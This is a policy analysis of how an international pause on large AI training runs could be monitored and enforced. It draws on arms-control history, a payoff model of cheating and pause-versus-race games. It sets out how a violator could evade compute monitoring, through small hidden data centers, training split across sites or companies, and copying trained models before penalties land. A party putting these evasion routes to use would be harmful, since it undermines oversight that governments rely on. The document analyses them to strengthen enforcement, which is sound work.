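A data center of 10,000 H100s performs about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the limit is well above that, a violator in a hurry needs a facility that satellites would probably reveal, but it could exceed a lower limit at a site too small for them to recognize reliably. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets a limit low enough for such a site to exceed and has no policy for finding hidden capacity. A patient violator needs even fewer chips, since a year-long run takes roughly a quarter as many as a 100-day run.

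Because algorithms improve, a government that wants to keep a capability out of reach has to keep lowering the compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten treat each threshold as applying to one point in time and do not estimate how quickly it would have to fall. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that once required 10^27 FLOP would require 3.7 × 10^25 after three years. The facility needed to reach it in 100 days would shrink from 290,000 H100s to about 10,700, close to the size at which satellite detection begins to fail. This would take longer if a pause slowed research as well as training, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

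Better chips have a similar effect, because satellites and power meters measure heat and electricity rather than computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt building could hold about four times as much computing power after three years. This helps a violator only if new chips escape tracking, since someone with a hidden stock of old chips gains from better algorithms but not from better hardware.

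Training can also be split across several sites, so that none has to be large. In June 2026 Epoch described clusters that link several data center campuses as uncommon, though developers had demonstrated them below frontier scale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, but add that training methods which need less communication between chips could eventually make them usable. A training run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days could be done at three sites of about 1,000 H100-equivalents each, and the cooling equipment at a site that size looks like a hotel's.

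However, using more sites also gives searchers more chances to find one. If they would have a 90% chance of finding one large site, splitting it into ten lowers their chance of finding at least one only if each small site has less than about a 21% chance of being found. This assumes that the discoveries are independent, which they may not be. The sites share an owner, suppliers and staff, so one discovery could lead to the others, which supports Baker and colleagues' case for whistleblowers and chain-of-custody checks.

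Small hidden sites would still be far below the frontier. The largest facility in Epoch's data has more than 100 times the capacity of a 10,000-H100 facility, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Early in a pause, secretly overtaking the leading developers would require a very large hidden cluster. Smaller sites matter more if the limit is well below the frontier, or if the pause lasts for years and hidden projects benefit from better algorithms while everyone else waits.

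### Why new chips are easier to follow than old ones

New AI chips are easier to track than existing ones, which could be in any of thousands of buildings and may have changed hands since their maker sold them. New chips have to come from one of a few factories. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory, and no alternative matches it in scale and reliability. Inspectors at these factories and packaging plants could record nearly every new chip before it shipped.

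Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that keeps a record of each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. Governments would by default refuse any transfer of chips or chip-making equipment outside the regime, and would halt production at factories that inspectors could not track. If tracking failed, they could stop production altogether. Inspectors can count chips, but refusing transfers and halting production requires legal power over companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

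Lowering the threshold also weakens this method less. Diverting 1,000 chips in transit is easier than diverting 100,000, but each missing chip still leaves a gap in the record. A secret factory would be the larger worry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible for frontier chips today because the plants are too large and complex. They also point out that even a simpler factory would be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

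Researchers disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years, while Ansari warns that the period in which its concentration makes hardware governance workable is already narrowing. China is the clearest exception to a chain run by the United States and its partners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed. Chinese companies owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but a tracking system that left out Chinese production would have a growing gap.

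The amount of compute a registry misses depends heavily on when tracking starts. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that continued, the chips sold in the next 12 months would have about 1.5 times the capacity of all those sold before. A registry that began today and recorded every new chip would cover about 60% of the world's AI compute after one year and 84% after two, even if nobody declared or found any older chips. Each year of delay would multiply the compute missing from the registry by about 2.5.

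## Why does detecting a violation not stop it?

In the early 1960s, much of the debate over a nuclear test ban was about how to detect secret tests. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1960 RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, and again in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection – What?*, that a government tempted to cheat considers both its chance of being caught and what others will do if they catch it. The risk of detection does not deter a government that expects the gains from cheating to outweigh the consequences.

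Fred Iklé wrote in 1961 that even if inspectors are very likely to detect a violation, a nation will go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). A government that sponsors a banned training run could try to discourage a response by threatening to cut off trade, circumvent a chip embargo by smuggling, and absorb the embargo's effects by stockpiling chips beforehand.

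Iklé found a weakness in each possible reaction to a violation. He doubted that world opinion would do a violator lasting harm, because "memory is so short." He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might hesitate to risk more promising long-term policies to punish something already done. He thought political and economic sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive.

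A restorative measure returns the military situation to what it was before the agreement. In a compute pause, the nearest equivalent is for the other parties to resume training. Iklé considered restorative measures a weak deterrent because a violator who escapes detection gets ahead, and one who is caught is no worse off than before the agreement: "heads you lose, tails we're even." A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off, but it requires what Iklé called a double sacrifice from the injured countries, which must spend more on defense and risk a more intense military competition.

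Iklé was pessimistic, but he did not conclude that arms control was useless, and he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wanted governments to study how a violator might escape the penalty as carefully as they studied how it might escape detection.

### Six steps from an alarm to an effect

Suppose the platform raises an alarm on day 30 because the 10-megawatt data center has passed the 10^25 FLOP limit. Several groups must act before the alarm affects the chips, and most of them do not work for the platform.

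| Step | Who controls it | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the evidence | The platform's analysts, and the operator who holds the original data | The operator delays access or blames a malfunction |
| Attribute the act | Investigators, intelligence agencies and the host government | The operator, its customer and the government blame one another |
| Declare a breach | A regulator or court within a country; the member states under a treaty | Members dispute the rule or block the vote |
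| Choose a measure | Governments | Each waits for another to bear the cost |
| Apply it | Police, customs officers, chip suppliers, power companies | A court suspends the order, or smugglers get around it |
| Wait for it to work | Mainly the violator | The violator finishes the run first |

Someone has to decide how much proof of a violation is enough to act on. In early 1963, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections.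 Governments enforcing a compute pause would have to make a similar judgment, such as whether 95% confidence that a company has broken the rules justifies cutting off its power.

The evidence must also persuade people outside the platform. Iklé wanted it to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial." Roberts reports that many American allies came to distrust US evidence of treaty violations, but adds that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator. Cankaya's auditing room, which releases a result only when computers trusted by rival parties agree, could answer sincere doubts, but it would do less to persuade governments that dispute evidence to avoid imposing a punishment.

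Even good evidence of which chips did the work may not show who ordered it. If the data center rents out its chips, the violator could be a customer, the cloud company or a government acting through either. A violator can also split the work. If four companies in different countries each perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP of one training run, none passes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, though the run totals 1.2 × 10^25. The War on the Rocks article treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a secret cluster.

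After monitoring detects a violation, a regulator, a court or the members of a treaty must still declare a breach, and they may refuse. The article describes a hypothetical US-China agreement in which the two sides agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. That would leave less to negotiate during a crisis, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular violation met the definition.

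Governments that agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a response is worthwhile. Roberts observes that if cheating does not endanger a treaty's other members, a coalition willing to enforce the treaty may never form. Middle Eastern governments, for instance, showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country without an AI industry might likewise hesitate to sacrifice trade over a training run abroad, unless it believed the resulting model endangered everyone.

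Some measures stop a training run sooner than others. Cutting the power stops it at once, if the operator or the power company obeys the order. An export ban doesn't remove chips already installed, so an operator that already has its 10,000 H100s can still finish the run. Violators also use the delay to resist enforcement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, studied four cases of arms control violations that lasted for years, whereas a training run can be over within a month. The institute chose long cases to follow how violators and enforcers reacted to each other, so they don't show how long the delay typically is.

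A government dealing with a private domestic company controls most of these steps and could complete them quickly. Between states, a different party may control each step.

Research on verification has mostly not addressed how to respond to a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts enforcement outside its scope. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify what response should follow or what would make it a deterrent. They also leave open who would run the control regime, what would trigger a response and how the parties would settle disputes. They think these institutional questions determine whether technically feasible enforcement can happen in practice.

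### A model of the decision to cheat

A small model makes Iklé's argument more precise. It uses five quantities:

- G is what the violator gains by completing the banned run.
- L is what the violator loses if a penalty follows.
- d is the chance of detection.
- s is the chance that detection stops the run in time.
- r is the chance that detection brings the penalty.

If obeying the rule is worth zero, the expected payoff from cheating is

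(1 − ds)G − drL.

The first term is the gain, reduced by the chance that somebody detects and stops the run. The second is the expected penalty. Cheating is worthwhile whenever the result is above zero. Suppose the gain, G, is 10 and the penalty, L, is 40, four times as large.

| Case | d | s | r | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detection, weak response | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
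| Perfect detection, weak response | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Good detection, likelier penalty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.8 |
| Good detection, run usually stopped in time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

Making detection certain reduces the payoff from a violation by only 0.4. Raising the chance of a penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces it by 7.2, and so does raising the chance of stopping the run from zero to 0.8. The formula only counts detection multiplied by one of these two chances, so detection deters little when both are small.

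Cankaya's condition, that the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain, is the special case in which a penalty always follows detection. With r = 1 and s = 0, the violator in the first row would expect to lose 26 instead of gaining 6.4, and the whole difference comes from doubt about the response.

The second row also describes a violator who cheats openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft with the lowest compute limit, acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent overt ones. It relies on enforcement and nonproliferation (keeping the necessary technology from spreading) to prevent those. States have openly defied treaties before. Germany remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936, and no treaty party acted to reverse it, as the Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran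 Won't Be Cranked Back Up* notes.

The formula also shows the weakness Iklé saw in restorative measures. Suppose the other parties always resume training after they detect a violation, and this cancels the violator's whole gain but does no further damage. This has the same effect on the payoff as stopping every detected run without a penalty. The violator's expected payoff is then 1 at 90% detection and zero at 100%. It cannot fall below zero, so the violator risks only the cost of the attempt.

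Monitoring can raise r as well as d, because good evidence makes a penalty more likely. Suppose there are five steps from confirming the evidence to applying a measure, and each has a 63% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. Then r is about 0.1 (0.63^5). Flawless evidence might make confirmation and attribution certain, leaving three uncertain steps and raising r to about 0.25 (0.63^3). At 90% detection, the payoff from cheating would drop sharply, from 6.4 to about 1, but cheating would still be worthwhile.

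Detecting more violations can also weaken deterrence. Suppose a platform starts in the third row, where the payoff from cheating is −0.8, and then lowers its standard of proof. It detects 99% of violations instead of 90%, but it also raises more false alarms. If governments come to doubt its reports and r falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the payoff from cheating rises to about 2.1.

Monitoring can also reduce the gain from cheating. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 American report, sets out a framework that includes how inspections affect the value of evasion as well as the chance of detecting it. A violator who has to spread a run over small hidden sites may finish later or settle for a weaker model. If this cut G from 10 to 3, the payoff in the first row would be −0.6, with no change in the response. Deterrence would still depend on the 10% chance of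 a penalty, since without it the payoff would be 3.

Governments could also threaten a larger penalty. With d at 0.9 and r at 0.1, L would have to exceed 111 for cheating to stop being worthwhile. But harsher penalties usually place a greater burden on the governments imposing them, so r is likely to fall as L rises.

### How much time does a response have?

A run can be stopped only if the response arrives before it finishes. A Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that a workable verification system must be able to detect militarily significant violations in time for an appropriate response.

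The time available varies enormously among the published proposals. The table assumes 40% efficiency, as before.

| Training banned above | Proposal | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 29 days | 3 days |
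| 10^27 FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 8 years | 289 days |

Suppose governments take a week to confirm the evidence, a week to attribute the act, two weeks to declare a breach, and another week to choose and apply a shutdown. Five weeks would be fast for a dispute between major powers. If monitoring detected the run on its first day, a violator with 10,000 H100s would still pass both 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP before anyone cut the power. In the same five weeks, a run toward 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would be only about an eighth complete.

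These figures favor the platform because they assume an alarm on the first day, which requires live monitoring. Random checks of stored records can make detection very likely, but they may come weeks after the computation, too late to stop the run.

Three of the four proposals also set a lower threshold, above which training needs a license or is monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten list this threshold as 10^22 FLOP for the proposal that bans training above 10^24, and as 10^25 for the two that ban it above 10^27. Each threshold is a hundredth of the banned level, so a run that crosses it without permission still has 99% of the computation to do before it reaches that level. If the run uses 100,000 H100s, governments have 286 days' notice under a limit of 10^27, but only about seven hours under a limit of 10^24.

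*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* go further by limiting processing speed to 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second respectively. The first figure is the full theoretical speed of 10,000 H100s, which would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. To get there sooner, a violator would first have to assemble a bigger cluster. If inspectors noticed the extra chips arriving, governments could begin to respond before training started.

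A low limit on total compute is more useful than the table may suggest, because a violator can pass it long before completing a dangerous model. If governments mainly fear models trained with 10^27 FLOP, a violator with 100,000 H100s would pass a 10^24 limit within seven hours but still need more than nine months of training. Governments would therefore have most of their response time after the breach. However, enforcing a low limit requires finding much smaller sites, and better algorithms would shorten the time between the breach and the dangerous model.

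*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that verification and enforcement should raise the cost of violations by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A 29-day run would then take about eight years. That would leave time for slow diplomacy, but only if the measures slowed the run as well as detecting it.

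### Why a late penalty may not undo the model

A trained model is a set of numbers in a file, and its owner can copy it. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Shutting down the data center after the run leaves every copy intact. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. By the time the violator is penalized, the model may have written better training software or generated data for a successor, and the violator would keep those too.

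Inspectors can watch an operator delete a model, as they can watch workers dismantle a missile, but they would have great difficulty showing that no other copy of the model existed. A penalty imposed after a training run may prevent a second one by adding to the loss that the next violator expects, but it does not take back the gain from the first.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes an arrangement that could stop a violation. The hardware encrypts the output of a training run so that the operator cannot open it without a key from the verifier. If the checks reveal inconsistencies, the verifier withholds the key until the operator resolves them. The operator has paid for months of computing and wants to use the result, so it has a reason to cooperate. If the two sides never agree, the operator would presumably never get the model and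 would have to train it again.

This raises s in the formula even though the run has finished, because the violator cannot use the result. It also gives the verifier an enforcement power that an ordinary monitoring platform lacks. However, the arrangement covers only models trained inside it. An operator who trains on hidden chips, or who bypasses the encryption before the run starts, does not need the key.

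### When would detection alone be enough?

If s and r are both zero, the payoff from cheating is G, no matter how good detection becomes. Detection alone deters cheating only if the gain disappears or getting caught itself harms the cheater.

If a government wanted to train only because it feared that its rival was training in secret, evidence of the rival's restraint would remove its reason to cheat, and monitoring might work without any threat of punishment. But the War on the Rocks article cautions that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. It argues that if a large enough lead in AI would be lasting and decisive, the leading country would have no incentive even to take part in monitoring.

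Getting caught might also hurt a violator even without official punishment. Engineers might resign, customers might leave, or investors might withdraw. With a gain of 10 and a 90% chance of detection, those losses would have to exceed about 11 to deter the violator. A company that depends on its staff and customers could plausibly face losses that large. A government that trains a model in a military program is much less exposed to them, and Iklé's doubts about world opinion apply most strongly to it.

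The other parties could also resume training as soon as they saw the violation, without waiting for a treaty body to act. This is probably the fastest response, but it ends the pause, and as a restorative measure it has the weakness that Iklé identified. If the violator's head start lasted, resuming might not even restore the balance.

Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes, because s and r in the formula are the violator's own estimates. A government might therefore obey out of fear of a penalty that nobody would have imposed. Monitoring could then appear to be enough by itself until the first detected violation went unpunished, after which other parties would probably lower their estimates too.

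## Can monitoring produce restraint without penalties?

A government that races only because it fears its rival is racing might stop once a monitoring platform showed that the rival had stopped. Harack (2026) similarly argues in *AI Verification* that peace is possible as long as it looks preferable to war, and that keeping it that way may require credible evidence, for instance that a rival is not building superintelligence or turning civilian data centers to military use.

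Whether such evidence is enough depends on what each side would gain by racing alone. Suppose two governments each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoffs in two versions of this choice, which differ in one number.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |
| One races alone | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other |

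### When each side races only out of fear

In the assurance game, a shared pause is the best outcome for both sides, and the worst is pausing alone. Let p be the probability that a government assigns to its rival pausing. It can expect 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Pausing is better when

4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at 50% will therefore race, even though both sides would be better off pausing. It doesn't need a threat to change its mind, only evidence that raises its estimate above two thirds. Suppose the platform would detect a racing rival 90% of the time and wrongly accuse a pausing one 5% of the time. If it reports no violation, the estimate rises to

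(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90,

and the government pauses.

A more suspicious government needs better monitoring. Leaving false alarms aside, a government that starts out 50% confident of compliance needs a platform that would detect more than half of all violations, including those at hidden sites. One that starts out 20% confident needs a platform that would detect more than 87.5% of them.

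An alarm has the opposite effect. With the same error rates, one alarm would lower the government's estimate from 90% to about 35%, and the government would start racing. If the alarm was false, both sides would lose a pause they both wanted. Each side also has to believe that the other is reassured, because a rival with good intentions may still race out of fear. This is a reason to use a shared platform that reports to both governments at once.

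### When racing alone is the best outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival pauses with probability p, a government can expect 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, from racing and 4p from pausing. Racing is ahead by 2 − p, which is at least 1, so it is always better in a single round. Proof that the rival has paused doesn't change the choice, because the government can then expect 5 from racing and only 4 from pausing.

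People who know the AI race well disagree about which game it resembles. Anthropic's conditional pledge to slow down if others verifiably do fits the assurance game. An essay in Lawfare gives reasons for both temptation and fear, since the winner might gain unassailable military dominance and coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. In an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, China has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains by slowing everyone else down while trying to speed itself up.

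If even one government is tempted to race, it will do so in any single round, so a rival that would have preferred a shared pause will race too. Monitoring cannot show in advance whether a government is tempted, because instruments on chips record what an operator does, not what its government wants. A government waiting for a good moment to break out looks the same as one that is content to pause.

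### What repetition adds

Governments would face this choice many times, which makes restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side follows the grim strategy, pausing until the other races and then racing forever. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts there will be a next round.

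Continuing to pause is worth 4 in every round, or 4/(1 − δ) in total. A cheater gets 5 once and 2 in every later round. The pause holds if

4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

That is a modest amount of patience. If retaliation were milder, with both sides racing for one round and then returning to the pause, δ would have to be at least 1/2.

In this calculation, the threat to resume racing deters cheating because retaliation would lower the cheater's payoff by 2 in every later round. Retaliation is a form of enforcement, even though the injured party carries it out and no court or formal sanction is involved. With monitoring alone, the rival would see every violation but never retaliate, and the cheater would receive 5 in every round.

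Monitoring still matters because each side can retaliate only against violations it knows about. If the platform detects ongoing cheating with probability d in each round, and both sides race forever once it does, the pause holds when their patience, δ, is at least 1/(1 + 2d). That minimum is 0.5 if d is 50%, and about 0.83 if d is 10%.

The argument can fail if one breach yields a lasting lead. Suppose the cheater's head start earns it x instead of 2 in each round of the race that follows. The pause then holds only if δ is at least 1/(5 − x). If x is 3, the requirement rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If x is 4 or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the cheater does at least as well in the race as it did in the pause. A government may also expect the next round to decide the contest permanently. If it sees less than a one-in-three chance that retaliation will still matter afterwards, its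 δ is below 1/3 and it will cheat.

### Do states keep agreements without being forced to?

Scholars of international law have a similar dispute about treaties in general. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They concede that nobody can prove this statistically, but say the same of the opposite assumption, that states comply only when it suits them. They argue that officials lack the time to reassess the pros and cons before every decision, so they follow the established rule, and anyone who wants to break it faces a heavy burden of persuasion. They also argue that governments negotiate treaties to fit their interests and feel some obligation to obey the law.

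Chayes and Chayes, who belong to what political scientists call the managerial school, argue that states seldom break treaties willfully. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or the required changes take time. A government that has promised to reduce sulfur dioxide emissions, for example, must get power companies and drivers to emit less, which takes legislation, expertise and money. A government that had promised a compute pause would likewise have to control private data centers. Its promise could also be ambiguous, since the parties might honestly disagree about whether further training of an existing model belongs to the original run. In their view, penalties do little to solve such problems, so Chayes and Chayes prefer clearer rules, technical help and better ways to settle disputes.

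Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but doubt that this makes enforcement unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign and tend to choose ones they can easily keep. Similarly, a school orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which they call its depth of cooperation.

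In a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty as the cuts get deeper, so it takes longer retaliation to deter cheating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5% cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%, although the states in the model are patient, with a discount factor of 0.95.

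Some of the history fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%, so neither side had much reason to cheat. When governments agreed to open trade further in the 1990s, they also made it much easier to authorize retaliation against violators. The agreements that cut missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they were deep and had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built without the agreements. The political scientist Dai notes that a treaty without formal penalties can still benefit from fear of punishment, and reads the work of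 Downs and colleagues as showing this for some US-Soviet agreements.

Both schools cite oil tankers in support of their view. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. New rules then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors can check much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues agree that the easier monitoring was critical, but point out that ports could also turn away a ship without the right certificate or detain it, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

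The managerial school argues that likely discovery deters violations by lowering their expected benefit, "regardless of the prospect of sanctions," as Chayes and Chayes put it in a passage quoted by Downs and colleagues. This is convincing where cheating is beneficial only while it stays secret, but less so for AI training, because a model works just as well after others learn it exists. Downs and colleagues reply, citing Iklé, that transparency almost always matters because of the reaction it provokes.

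A compute pause would be a deep commitment, since the leading developers would have to give up the activity in which they compete. States' good record of complying with shallower treaties is therefore weak evidence that they would comply with a pause without enforcement. The managerial remedies would still suit many smaller breaches, such as a late declaration or a disputed FLOP count.

Even Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, because such changes can remove the incentive to cheat. In the games above, this would mean lowering the payoff from racing alone from 5 to below 4. A government that expects 5 from winning would value racing alone at less than 4 if it came to believe that doing so had more than a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth zero. Evidence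 about the dangers of AI might then help a pause more than evidence about compliance. But Downs and colleagues caution that we know little about how to change preferences deliberately, and rather more about how to enforce agreements.

### Why governments may refuse the monitoring they need

Two governments that both want a pause may fail to agree on how to verify it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could secretly arm and a rival that watches it. Greater openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but it can also reveal where the state is weak, which helps the rival in a war or an arms race.

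Monitoring must therefore make detection likely enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterrence requires an 80% chance of detection, but the most intrusive inspections that the inspected state can safely allow provide only 60%, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman find that if openness revealed nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always make an agreement possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation immediately and respond as it would have without an agreement. Signing would therefore leave neither side militarily worse off, and both would save the cost of arming for as long as the agreement lasted.

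This is probably the strongest theoretical result in favor of monitoring, but it still relies on penalties. The monitoring state rewards compliance with concessions on other disputes and withdraws them when it detects cheating, after which both sides return to arming or conflict. These concessions partly explain why an agreement can survive a temptation to cheat that would break it in the simple repeated game. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm.

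Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining inspections could not reassure other governments, and this failure contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

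Data centers are large and easy to count, but inspecting their work without exposing other secrets is much harder. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. Inspectors checking a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. A lower compute threshold would probably worsen this trade-off between verification and secrecy, since inspectors would need access to more sites.

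Engineers hope to ease the trade-off by letting a verifier test private data without seeing it. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization. Programmers can write such code to keep and transmit only the agreed result, which is an advantage over human inspectors, who remember what they see. Harack thinks existing technology is good enough to start with commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from a country with the cyber capabilities of the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

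Daley is less sure that technology will settle the problem. Even a narrow report, repeated over months and combined with satellite images and hiring data, could reveal the schedule of a laboratory's experiments. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can cite that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis adds to the fear because it extracts more from the same data, so a more capable monitor can make an agreement harder to reach.

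### An agreement that only gives warning

Daley considers a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it, but would not have to limit its size. National laws would oblige AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and request access to a site if something looked wrong.

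Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap." It is meant to prevent surprise. A government that can see what its rival is training doesn't have to prepare for the worst it can imagine or rush to mobilize over a rumor. The bargain makes most sense if both sides expect development to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

The parties to such an agreement would give up secrecy, but they could still train whatever they liked. That makes the agreement fairly shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, so it should need less enforcement than a pause. It would still need some, because it prohibits large undeclared runs. Daley suggests consequences such as closer inspection and a suspension of reciprocal market access. He also wants monitoring during training, because discovering a run after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning."

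Warning also wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down. Governments racing out of fear might relax if they learned that a rival's training runs were smaller than they had assumed, but they might speed up if the runs were larger. A warning system based on training compute would miss gains that need no new training run, such as those from giving a finished model more computation to reason with.

A modest agreement may still be easier to reach. In a later book, Vaynman finds that political change within countries, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then tend to hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive verification. Rivals that had expected deception might find a warning agreement too lightly monitored to trust.

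### Publicity, reputation and whistleblowers

Publishing a finding can put pressure on a violator even if no government has decided to punish it. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty makes other states react more strongly to an act that would otherwise be lawful. A Soviet missile defense system, they write, would have drawn a limited American response if no treaty had banned it, but building one in breach of a treaty would have provoked hostility "across the board" and damaged cooperation for a long time. A government that expects to need other agreements therefore has reason to avoid a reputation for breaking them.

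This pressure works only if other governments are willing to publicize the breach and react to it. NIPP (2026), which is skeptical of arms control, contends that Washington usually hesitates to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Governments may also stay silent because, as Coe and Vaynman note, publishing the evidence can make the next violation harder to detect and weaken other states' incentives to comply once they know someone has cheated.

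A finding of a violation might also help people inside the country who want it to comply. According to Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, international institutions are likely to have this effect only when those people are strong enough to win with outside help but would probably have lost without it. A finding could therefore help opponents of a training run who are already nearly strong enough to stop it, but it would do little where the government can silence them.

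Whistleblowers mainly make detection more likely. This is valuable in the assurance game because they can confirm or contradict instrument readings. Employees who would not come forward may still answer an inspector's questions. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers and question them about their work. It predicts that this would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide, and leaves enforcement of the slowdown to governments.

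## What happened when treaty monitors found violations?

Nuclear inspectors have a fairly good record of detecting violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest widely used verification system for each has no known major failure. Weaker early systems missed some secret facilities. Governments have a much more mixed record of acting on what monitors find.

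Four cases show who had the power to act when monitors found violations. They cannot show how often detection leads to action, partly because when fear of detection prevents a violation, there is no case to study.

| Case | Who monitored | What the monitors could do | Who could act on a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Measure, take samples, request access, report | UN Security Council; individual governments |
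| INF Treaty | The US and Russian governments | Gather intelligence, raise complaints | The same two governments |
| Iran | IAEA | As in North Korea | Security Council; parties to the 2015 nuclear deal; individual governments |
| CFC-11 | Atmospheric scientists | Measure and publish | The Chinese government; members of the Montreal Protocol |

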